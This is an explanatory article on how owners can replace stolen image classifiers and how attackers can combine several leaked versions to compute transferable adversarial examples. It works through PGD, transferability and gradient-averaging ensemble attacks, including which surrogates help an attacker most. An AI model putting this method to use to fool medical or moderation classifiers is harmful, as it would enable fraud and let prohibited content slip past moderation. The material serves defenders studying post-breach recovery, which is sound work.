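# Replacing a stolen classifier: successive model versions and group-based attacks

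## Leaked classifiers and what their owners can do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph of a skin lesion one of seven diagnoses, or label a computer file "malicious" or "benign". Many classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. The owner sets these by training the network on labelled examples. Someone who steals the parameters can compute inputs that the classifier will mislabel. The owner can respond by deploying a different model, but many of the inputs that fool the stolen model will also fool its replacement. A thief who also steals the replacement can use both models to attack the third.

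Two papers from overlapping teams at the University of Chicago address this problem, *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024). Both treat the owner's models as a series of *versions* that perform the same task and go into service one at a time. Ding and colleagues give insurance fraud as one motive for an attack. Insurers use image classifiers to verify diagnoses, and a physician who misreports a condition would profit from an image that the classifier mislabels. Some users also want to get prohibited pictures past content moderation.

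### How an attacker computes an adversarial example

Training a classifier requires a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures the error of a model with parameters θ on an input x with label y. The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the label "benign" a probability of 0.9, the loss for "benign" is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6.

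During training, the owner computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead computes how the loss changes with each part of the input, which gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL. For an image, this gradient has one number per pixel value, and the number's sign shows whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the loss.

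An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the change, most commonly by setting the maximum amount any pixel value may move. Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.03 for CIFAR10 (a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object), 0.05 for skin lesions and 0.25 for faces. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is less than eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

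Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update rule, which with the gradient taken at the current point reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes and xᵗ is the altered input after t steps. At each step the attacker computes the input gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. (A single step of size ε gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.)

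As written, the rule gives an untargeted attack: it raises the loss on the correct label y, and the attacker accepts any wrong label that results. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so they put that label into the loss and subtract the step to lower the loss. Both Chicago papers focus on targeted attacks.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two small image datasets and does not prove the conjecture.

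Two other attacks recur in work on leaked models. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, has no fixed budget and instead minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the attack loss. A binary search finds the best c. EAD, the elastic-net attack, works the same way but measures size as a weighted sum of two norms, L1 (the total of the absolute changes) and L2 (the Euclidean length). When Shan and colleagues ran PGD, CW and EAD on four image tasks, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on average against the models used to compute them.

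### What a leak gives the attacker

All three attacks need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters has *white-box access*. One who can only send inputs and read the answers has *black-box access*, and must either infer a useful direction from many queries or train a surrogate model, a stand-in whose parameters the attacker does know. Shan and colleagues consider both methods weaker than a white-box attack and say existing defences protect against them reasonably well. Those defences depend on the attacker not knowing the model, so they stop working once it leaks. With the leaked model, the attacker can also do the whole computation on their own hardware, without sending the owner any suspicious queries.

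Models leak in several ways. Intruders breach servers through unpatched software, deceptive emails to staff, or suppliers' code that has been tampered with. Insiders copy files. Researchers have recovered parameters through side channels, the physical or timing traces that a computation leaves in a shared processor or memory. Owners sometimes publish the weights themselves, as in the Gmail case that *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines. Customers also already have a copy of any model that runs on their devices. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) surveyed 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models did nothing to protect them, and that even encrypted models were easy to recover.

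The best-documented case of extraction from a device concerns Cylance, whose antivirus product used a neural network to score files. The security firm Skylight Cyber recovered the model from the installed software, although Cylance had encrypted it, and studied which features of a file raised its score (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019). By making simple additions to malicious files, Skylight then got close to 90% of a sample of 384 past the product. The researchers read the model's code and data and used no gradients, so the case shows the value of white-box access more than that of PGD.

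Cylance's response is an early example of replacement after a leak. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the company learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and by 21 July had deployed an altered model that dropped the features most open to tampering. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". CERT, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, disagreed because it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. In September, Skylight wrote that its original method still worked on the home edition. Extraction of this kind is probably getting faster. Elze reports in *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* that, with help from language models, reverse engineering five commercial security products took days instead of the weeks it had once taken.

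The clearest recent case of a server breach is Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders broke in twice in October 2026. Fireworks later said they had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks has not said what the models were for, and the thieves seem to have wanted access credentials they could resell. The case shows that model files and training data can be taken from a commercial server together, but it is not evidence that anyone used them to compute adversarial examples.

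### The owner's options

An owner who learns of a leak can keep the model in service and hope that nobody exploits it. Given the 97.2% figure, this makes sense only if nobody would gain much from a wrong label.

Withdrawing the service is safe and sometimes practical. Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks for classification jobs behind a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion disabled the feature after the breach, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion could do without the feature for a while, but a hospital that relies on a diagnostic classifier, or a platform that screens millions of uploads, may not have that choice.

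In some fields, the owner of a leaked classifier cannot feasibly collect new training data and start again. The HAM10000 dataset of skin lesions contains only 10,015 images, but Shan and colleagues note that it took 20 years to collect from two medical sites, in Austria and Australia. Each image must match a specific pathology, staff must remove anything that identifies the patient, and specialists must then check and label the image. An owner with more money and more clinics could surely go faster, but would be very unlikely to finish within the days or weeks that a service can stay suspended. For a moderation classifier, the owner must lawfully obtain images of extreme violence or child abuse and ask people to look at them. New data would not solve the problem anyway, because attacks also transfer between models trained on different datasets.

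Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. If this training worked perfectly, a leak would hardly matter, because white-box access would not help the attacker. In 2017 the best CIFAR10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. Later methods have improved on that, but in 2022 Shan and colleagues still criticized the approach for its heavy computation, limited protection and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026)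 reports that the better a model resists adversarial examples, the more of its training data an attacker can reconstruct from it.

An owner can also take precautions before a theft. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes locking a network so that a stolen copy is practically useless without a secret key, and keeping the lock intact as the owner updates the model. The lock doesn't protect a model that leaked before it was locked, and it offers little protection if the thief also takes the key.

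The remaining option is to deploy a replacement trained on the data the owner already has, which keeps the service running. Its value depends on how many attacks on the old model also work on the new one. Ding and colleagues argue that retraining with only a different random starting point does not lower that number enough, so the owner has to make the versions differ on purpose. The owner can also combine replacement with the other options by adversarially training or locking each version.

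### The replacement protocol

Both Chicago papers assume the same sequence of events.

1. The owner trains version 1 and puts it on the serving machine.
2. An attacker obtains version i, the one in service at the time, along with anything else stored on that machine.
3. The owner detects the leak.
4. The owner retires version i for good and deploys version i+1, which performs the same task but differs from all the leaked versions.
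5. The attacker keeps versions 1 to i, computes adversarial examples on any or all of them, and sends these to version i+1.

If the attacker then steals version i+1, the sequence repeats from step 2, and the attacker now has one more model. The owner cannot know how many leaks will occur or when.

In step 4, the owner may wait for a leak before training the next version, or train several spares beforehand. Ding and colleagues point out that spares avoid an interval in which the owner must either leave a compromised model running or take the service down. Training spares takes computing time that may be wasted. The owner must also store them away from the serving machine, because a thief who finds them there could compromise them before they are deployed.

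Shan and colleagues spell out what the protocol takes for granted:

- The owner notices each leak.
- After the first recovery, the training data sits on an offline server that the attacker cannot reach.
- The attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the new version and has no white-box access to it.
- The attacker has a small sample of similar data, which the experiments set at 10% of the original training set.
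- Nobody can easily get a very similar model from another source.

The owner, for their part, does not know which attack method to expect.

### Which assumptions are fragile

Detection matters most, because if the owner does not notice that the version in service has been stolen, the attacker has white-box access to the live model, and separating that version from the next does not help. Ding and colleagues call the assumption that the owner will notice "not unrealistic". They cite decades of work on intrusion detection and secure access logs, and add that misclassifications cause downstream errors that investigators can trace back to the model.

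Such tools exist, but the events of October 2026 suggest that an owner cannot fully rely on them. Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), its first public notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that customers' account or model data had leaked. The company disclosed the exposure of incomplete model weights on 9 November. Until then, a model's owner would have had no clear reason to retire it. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, which traces an incident of its own to Fireworks, says its alerts never fired while an attacker read driver's licence data with valid credentials. Tracing errors back from their consequences works only after some attacks have succeeded. And when someone extracts a model from a device they own, there may be no log for the model's owner to inspect.

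The training data is also less secure than it looks. In the protocol, the owner moves the data offline only after detecting a breach, so an intruder who found it on the server the first time already has it. Even if the data is well guarded, some of it can be recovered from the model. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) shows that an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm, but not the random seed, can reconstruct some training images from a network's released parameters. These leaks matter because the 10% figure was chosen for the experiments and isn't based on measurements of real thieves. An attacker with most of the data could train convincing versions independently.

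The limit on queries is plausible for a paid service that ties each request to an account, but less plausible for one that must answer anonymous users. It fails for software like Cylance's, because every customer receives the replacement and can reverse-engineer it too. The protocol therefore suits models that stay on the owner's servers.

### Replacement and rotation

An owner who distrusts the alarms could retire versions on a fixed schedule, whether or not one has leaked. This would limit how long an attacker could benefit from an undetected theft, but it would use up versions faster. It would also make the protocol more like a separate family of schemes that rotate continuously among a pool of models.

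Writers on security call both rotation and replacement "moving-target defences", but the two address different threats. Under rotation, the owner keeps several models in use and switches among them, perhaps at every query, so that an attacker cannot tell which one will answer. A model taken out of use may return later. Under replacement, the owner uses one version at a time, retires it permanently once it leaks, and assumes that the attacker has all earlier versions. The difference is greatest when a breach occurs, because a single theft takes every model in a rotation pool if the whole pool is stored on the serving machine.

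## Why attacks on a leaked model also fool its replacement

An attacker who computes adversarial examples on a stolen version and sends them to its replacement is running a transfer attack, with the stolen version as the surrogate model. Shan and colleagues ran targeted attacks that succeeded 97.2% of the time on average against the leaked versions, and 86.6% of the time against the next version when no filter screened its inputs. Replacement alone therefore lowered the success rate by only about eleven percentage points, even though Shan and colleagues had added different unrelated images to each version's training data to make the versions differ.

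### Directional transferability

Ding and colleagues measure transfer between two versions by their *directional transferability*, the share of attacks succeeding on the leaked version that also succeed on the new one:

$$\mathcal{AT}(M_1 \to M_2) = \frac{\text{attacks computed on } M_1 \text{ that fool both } M_1 \text{ and } M_2}{\text{attacks computed on } M_1 \text{ that fool } M_1}$$

An attacker can test each attack on their own copy of the leaked version and discard the failures, so only attacks that work on that version count. Ding and colleagues generated 1,000 such attacks, ran them on the new version, and counted how many succeeded.

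The order of the two versions matters. Suppose an attacker tries to alter 1,000 images using version A, and then 1,000 images using version B, with these made-up results:

| Version the attacker holds | Attacks that fool it | Of those, attacks that also fool the other version | Directional transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | A → B: 80% |
| B | 600 | 180 | B → A: 30% |

The transfer rate is 80% when an owner deploys model A first and replaces it with B, but 30% when the order is reversed. The average of 55% is 25 percentage points off in either case.

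Transfer between real models can be lopsided in this way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. PGD attacks computed on the ordinary copy fooled the adversarially trained copy 0.4% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. These percentages include attacks that failed on the model used to compute them. Only 32.2% of the attacks computed on the adversarially trained copy fooled that copy itself, so transferability from it could be as high as 17% under Ding and colleagues' definition, which excludes such failures.

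### How one model's gradient affects another model's loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a first-order explanation of transfer. It treats the new model's loss as linear over the short distance that the attacker may move the input. Let ĝ be the input gradient of the leaked model's loss at an input x, and g the input gradient of the new model's loss at the same point. For a small change δ,

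$$\ell_{\text{new}}(x+\delta) \approx \ell_{\text{new}}(x) + \delta^{\top} g$$

The last term is a dot product, the sum of each entry of δ times the matching entry of g. If the attacker takes a step αĝ along the leaked model's gradient, the new model's loss changes by about α ĝᵀg. The loss rises if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, falls if it is negative, and barely changes if it is zero.

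Now suppose the perturbation budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε. The attacker's best step on the leaked model has length ε and points along ĝ, so the new model's loss changes by

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{new}} \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access to the new model, the attacker would point the step along g and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

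For an image with only two pixels, the leaked model's gradient might be (3, 4) and the new model's (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25 and the attack keeps 96% of its effect. If the new model's gradient were (4, −3), the dot product would be zero and the attack would have no first-order effect.

A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and their cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore far above chance, although in the linear approximation an attacker would still need four times the budget to match the white-box effect.

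The same reasoning applies to the budgets and goals in the Chicago papers. When the budget limits each pixel separately, as in their PGD attacks, the best linear step moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of ĝ. Transfer then depends on whether the two gradients agree in sign, especially at the pixels that affect the new model most. For a targeted attack, the gradients of the loss on the desired wrong label must agree.

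The approximation is most accurate for small changes and smooth losses. PGD also recomputes the gradient at each step, so the cosine at the starting point alone does not determine where the attack ends up. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label, because the model's label changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary.

### What Demontis and colleagues found

The derivation suggests that transfer depends on the size of the new model's gradient and on the angle between the two models' gradients. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as the variance of the loss at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples. If the loss surface changes a lot between these surrogates, an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists in only one of them.

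The researchers tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiment, classifiers had to tell eights from nines. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from a separate 5,900, and they repeated the experiment ten times. They used six kinds of learning algorithm, including linear classifiers, random forests and small neural networks, and trained a more complex and a less complex model of each kind. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients lined up with the target's. Targets with larger gradients were easier to fool, and less complex surrogates usually produced attacks that transferred better, because their losses were more stable.

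The neural networks in the digit experiment had only two hidden layers of 50 units each, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to modern classifiers. But attacks transferred between models that shared no training images, which suggests that training a replacement on new data would not be enough to protect it.

The results also suggest a difficulty with replacing versions in sequence, because each version is a target while it is in service and becomes a surrogate once it leaks. Regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions, can make a model less complex. This tends to shrink the gradients and so protects the model while it is in service. But if the model leaks, the same smoothness probably makes it more useful to the thief.

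### Why the gradients line up

Versions trained for the same task on the same data have to give the same answers on most ordinary inputs. Shan and colleagues argue that this leads them to learn similar decision surfaces. Where two models' decision boundaries are close and parallel, their gradients point across the boundaries in similar directions. But agreement on ordinary images does not by itself explain why models respond in the same way to changes too small for people to see.

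Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that these tiny changes alter patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

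It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the input. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, robust or not. Two models trained on similar data will therefore probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and an attack that reverses those features in one model will reverse them in the other.

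To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. They took an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and chose a different class for it, such as "cat".
2. They computed a small adversarial change that made an ordinary classifier label the image "cat".
3. They stored the altered image, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
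4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR10. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, it scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for ordinary training. But the changes might have added a trace of a robust feature of the new class, which could help explain the score. To rule this out, the researchers always mapped each class to the same wrong class, so that the visible features would point to the wrong answer and lower the test score. The classifier still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the scores were 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed mapping.

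They then connected this result to transfer by training five network architectures on a mislabelled set built with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on normal test images after this training, the more often attacks on the original ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary classifier with that architecture. This is a correlation across only five architectures, but it is what one would expect if shared fragile features caused transfer.

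The explanation is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite examples that another researcher designed not to transfer. Models could not learn to classify normal images from those examples, which supports the link between useful features and transfer but also shows that some attacks exploit something else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are useful in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but of little use in several methods that learn without labels. They call such features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". If an owner trains every version with the same supervised method, the versions would share these shortcuts too. The finding suggests that a different training method might produce different weaknesses, although Li and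 colleagues did not study a series of replacements.

### Why ordinary retraining changes so little

The simplest way to make a new version is to change the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, or the order of the training examples. Neither change alters the data, so the same features still predict the labels. Ding and colleagues argue that the resulting models will tend to converge on similar solutions. They note that these choices have no effect on a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, because the same data always yields the same boundary. Neural networks do end up with different parameters when the seed changes, so the claim that they tend toward similar solutions needs experimental support.

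A new architecture changes the model more, but it must still be trained on the same data. Ding and colleagues add that few architectures may perform well on a specialised task, and that switching to one of them is not guaranteed to reduce attack transfer by a useful amount.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on driving models transferred strongly despite both kinds of change. It tested visual patches built on one driving model against two others in simulation. These used the same type of network to process images but differed in later layers, and one had also received further training on driving data. Against one target, the patches kept the car on the attacker's route for its full length on all four routes. Against the other, apparently the one with further training, they did so for 79% to 100% of the length. A carmaker that replaced a leaked model through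 a routine software update could not assume that the update would stop such an attack. However, the test covered only four routes, and a patch can change its part of the scene without limit, so the results apply more to attacks with a large budget than to those with a small one.

### What weakens transfer, and how tests can overstate it

How often an attack transfers depends heavily on the attacker's goal and budget. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on three networks with other architectures, using 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The table gives average success rates on those three networks for plain PGD and for OPS, which was designed to transfer and was the strongest of the seven attacks they tested. Budgets are fractions of the full brightness range.

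| Goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS fooled the ResNet-50 itself at least 95% of the time in every row, so the low figures don't come from a failure of the attack on that model. A smaller budget leaves less room to compensate for imperfectly aligned gradients. A targeted attack must also move the input across one particular boundary of the new model, while an untargeted attack can cross any of them.

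Wang and colleagues warn that tests with the large untargeted budgets common in this field overstate how many weaknesses two models share. A large change can damage an image so badly that many models misread it for unrelated reasons. The choice of surrogate also affects the success rate. With the same permissive goal and budget as in the first row, plain PGD computed on an adversarially trained network fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the 4/255 untargeted test as the main measure, with targeted attacks as a further check.

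For a moderation service, a damaged image that gets past the classifier is a failure whatever the cause. But if random noise of the same size would have worked equally well, the attacker gained nothing from the leak, and making the versions more different would not help. General damage is unlikely to explain the 86.6% figure from Shan and colleagues, because their attacks were targeted and such damage would rarely produce one chosen label.

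The gap between that 86.6% and the zeros for targeted PGD in the table probably has more to do with the models. Shan and colleagues gave all versions of a classifier the same architecture and task data, while Wang and colleagues tested attacks across different architectures. Changing the architecture may therefore protect a replacement model more than Ding and colleagues suggest, at least against plain PGD. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wang and colleagues did not test two ordinary copies of one architecture against each other, and their networks may have differed in other ways. The OPS results show that a better attack method can recover some of the lost success.

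Weaker attacks also transfer poorly. Over 97% of the PGD examples that Shan and colleagues computed drove the leaked model's probability for the wrong label to 100%. When they stopped the attack at 90%, fewer than 20% of the examples transferred on three of the four tasks. An attack that barely crosses the leaked model's boundary can easily fail to cross the new model's, which is in a slightly different place.

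Transfer also weakens when the two models rely on different features. Few attacks transferred in either direction between the two copies of ResNet-50, because adversarial training had made one of them depend less on fragile patterns. An owner could therefore replace a leaked ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Repeating this defense after a second leak would be harder, because adversarially trained models tend to share weaknesses, and a thief who has stolen one model of each kind can compute attacks on both at once.

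## Group-based attacks: using several leaked versions at once

In a *group-based attack*, an attacker who has stolen four versions of a classifier uses them together to compute a single change to an input, then tries the changed input against the fifth version. The attacker could instead compute an adversarial example on each stolen version and try them in turn. Ding and colleagues, who define the group-based attack, also call it a compound transferability attack. They argue that an owner cannot stop it just by lowering the transfer rate between each pair of versions.

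### The objective

Suppose the attacker holds n leaked versions with parameters θ₁ to θₙ and wants the label yₜ. They look for the change δ that gives the lowest average loss on that label, within the set S of changes that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta_i, x+\delta, y_t)$$

For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the average loss on the correct label instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the only change to PGD is that the attacker averages the input gradients of all the leaked versions before each step. Using seven versions takes about seven times as much computation as using one, but a thief can probably manage that.

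Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, also tried averaging the models' probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, and found that averaging the losses worked best. Their attacker starts with equal weights on the surrogates, then raises and lowers one weight at a time, recomputes the attack, and queries the target, keeping whichever setting brings it closer to the chosen wrong label. With 20 surrogates, this took about three queries per image to reach a targeted success rate above 90% on ImageNet classifiers. The replacement protocol assumes that the attacker can send only a limited number of queries, and this result suggests the limit would have to be very tight. However, few thieves will hold 20 versions, and nobody had trained these public models to differ in their weaknesses.

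### Which examples the attacker sends

A low average loss does not mean that every leaked version is fooled, because very low losses on three versions can offset a high loss on a fourth. Ding and colleagues therefore consider two attackers. One sends any example that fools at least one leaked version. The other, whom they call "cautious", sends an example only if it fools all of them. In either case, the *compound transferability* is the share of the examples sent that also fool the current version. (For simple linear classifiers, the same quantity can be written as a ratio of areas.)

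A cautious attacker has fewer examples to send but can expect a larger share of them to work, which would suit someone who worries that failed attempts will attract attention. Caution made a modest difference against the eighth version of a CIFAR10 classifier, raising the success rate from 75% to 84%. More than 90% of the examples that fooled at least one leaked version already fooled all seven.

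These figures suggest that examples which fool only some of the leaked versions are almost useless. If 90% of the examples fool every leaked version and 84% of those succeed, they alone produce a success rate of about 76%, which accounts for the whole 75%. This assumes that the 90% figure, which Ding and colleagues give for the whole experiment, holds for the eighth version. Examples that fool every leaked version can still fail, as about one in six of the cautious attacker's did. Cai and colleagues likewise found that their attacks often fooled every surrogate but not the unseen target.

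### A worked example of the gain

In the linear approximation, the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers from a leaked version to the new version equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A simple illustrative model, not based on measurements of real classifiers, extends this to several leaks.

Suppose every version's input gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part s, shared by all versions, and a part pᵢ, private to version i. The shared part has squared length a and each private part has squared length b, with a + b = 1. The private parts are perpendicular to each other and to s, as unrelated directions nearly are in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between any two versions' gradients is then a.

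The average of n leaked gradients is

$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The shared part keeps its full length. The private parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average has squared length b/n, and the squared length of ḡ is a + b/n. The dot product of ḡ with the new version's gradient is a, because the two have only s in common. The cosine is therefore

$$\cos\theta_n = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a + b/n}}$$

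Additional leaked versions shrink the denominator but don't change the numerator. Because the attacker scales the averaged direction to use the whole perturbation budget, less of the budget goes to changes that work only on the old versions.

| Leaked versions used | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Limit for very large n | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

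The limit is √a. With a = 0.2, an attacker with many versions gets more than twice the alignment of any single version, and with a = 0.04, five times as much. An owner who measured only the similarity between pairs of versions would miss this. The limit is zero only if the shared part is zero, in which case every leaked gradient is perpendicular to the new one, and so is any average of them.

With a smaller shared part, the attacker still needs more leaked versions to approach the limit. The attacker reaches 71% of the limit when n equals b/a, which takes 4 leaks if a = 0.2 but 24 if a = 0.04. An owner who expects only two or three thefts can get real protection from low pairwise similarity.

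*SEGA* (2025) applies the same reasoning to programs that rate image quality, averaging the gradients of several source models to reduce the noise in any one of them. Shan and colleagues describe a similar effect in leaked classifiers. They adapted a defence that plants a "trapdoor" in a model, which is a deliberate weakness that draws attacks toward a recognisable pattern. They gave each version a different trapdoor, but the owner could recover from fewer than two leaks on average. Their explanation is that an attacker who optimises on several versions at once tends to find features the versions share, and so avoids the trapdoor in each.

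### Differences among the leaked versions can help the attacker

In the worked example, the leaked versions are as similar to each other as they are to the new one. Suppose instead that the cosine is r between any two leaked versions and c between each leaked version and the new one. The cosine for the group-based attack becomes

$$\cos\theta_n = \frac{c}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}}$$

With four leaks and c = 0.2, this gives 0.22 if the leaked versions are similar (r = 0.8) and 0.40 if their gradients are perpendicular (r = 0). For a given similarity to the new version, a thief is better off with leaked versions that differ from each other. So making the retired versions diverse doesn't help the owner unless the new version also differs from all of them.

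Attack designers already select surrogates this way. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors that starts with the two candidate models whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity, then adds dissimilar models until the group is large enough. A thief can make the same calculation, but only among the versions they have stolen.

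### Leaked models as a training sample

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare a group-based attack to training a model. In ordinary training, an owner adjusts a model's parameters to fit a sample of inputs and hopes the model will work on new ones. In a group-based attack, the attacker adjusts one input to fool the leaked versions, which serve as the training sample, and hopes it will also fool the replacement, which serves as the test case. An attack computed on a single version can overfit to that version, and using more versions reduces the overfitting.

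To make this precise, they suppose that someone draws models at random from a distribution. Let 𝕃(x) be the expected loss of input x over that distribution, measured on the label the attacker wants, and let x\* be the input within the budget that minimises it. This is the best common attack. The attacker cannot compute x\*, so they minimise the average loss on T surrogates and obtain x̂. If the surrogates are independent draws and x̂ approaches x\* as T grows, then

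$$T\left(\mathbb{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{L}(x^*)\right) \xrightarrow{d} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S \rVert_2^2$$

Here S is a normally distributed random vector whose spread does not depend on T, and the arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches that of the right. For large T, the gap between the attacker's result and the best common attack therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the number of surrogates halves the gap.

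The proof has three steps:

1. At x\*, the gradient of the expected loss is zero. The average gradient over T sampled models differs from zero only by chance, and by the central limit theorem this error has a size of about 1/√T.
2. An error of that size in the gradient moves the minimum by a similar amount, so x̂ lies about 1/√T away from x\*.
3. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, and the square of 1/√T is 1/T.

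The theorem concerns the gap to the best common attack, not how well that attack works. If the models share few weaknesses, the expected loss at x\* is high, and even unlimited leaks will not lower it. The limit of √a in the worked example illustrates this.

The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at both minima, which need not be true when the budget stops the attacker from going further. Attacks on images usually push many pixels to the edge of the budget. The theorem also applies to very large samples. For cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues derive a gap of about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in the input and T is the number of surrogates. Their images have 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the predicted gap is about 1,176, while the losses in their experiments ranged from roughly 0 to 10. They describe the theorems as "a sign of convergence" that is not directly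 related to their measurements.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, do not assume independence. They derive an upper bound on the same kind of gap. The bound tightens as the attacker adds surrogates and loosens as the surrogates become more dependent on each other. An attacker whose stolen versions are near copies therefore has a weaker guarantee than one whose versions differ, though a looser bound does not prove that the attack is weaker.

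In the experiments, attacks on a ResNet-18 used groups of up to 18 small networks trained on the same data, and their success rose steadily with group size. But the groups started with fully connected networks and added convolutional ones later. Since a ResNet is also convolutional, some of the rise may come from better surrogates rather than more of them.

### Success rates with up to 64 surrogates

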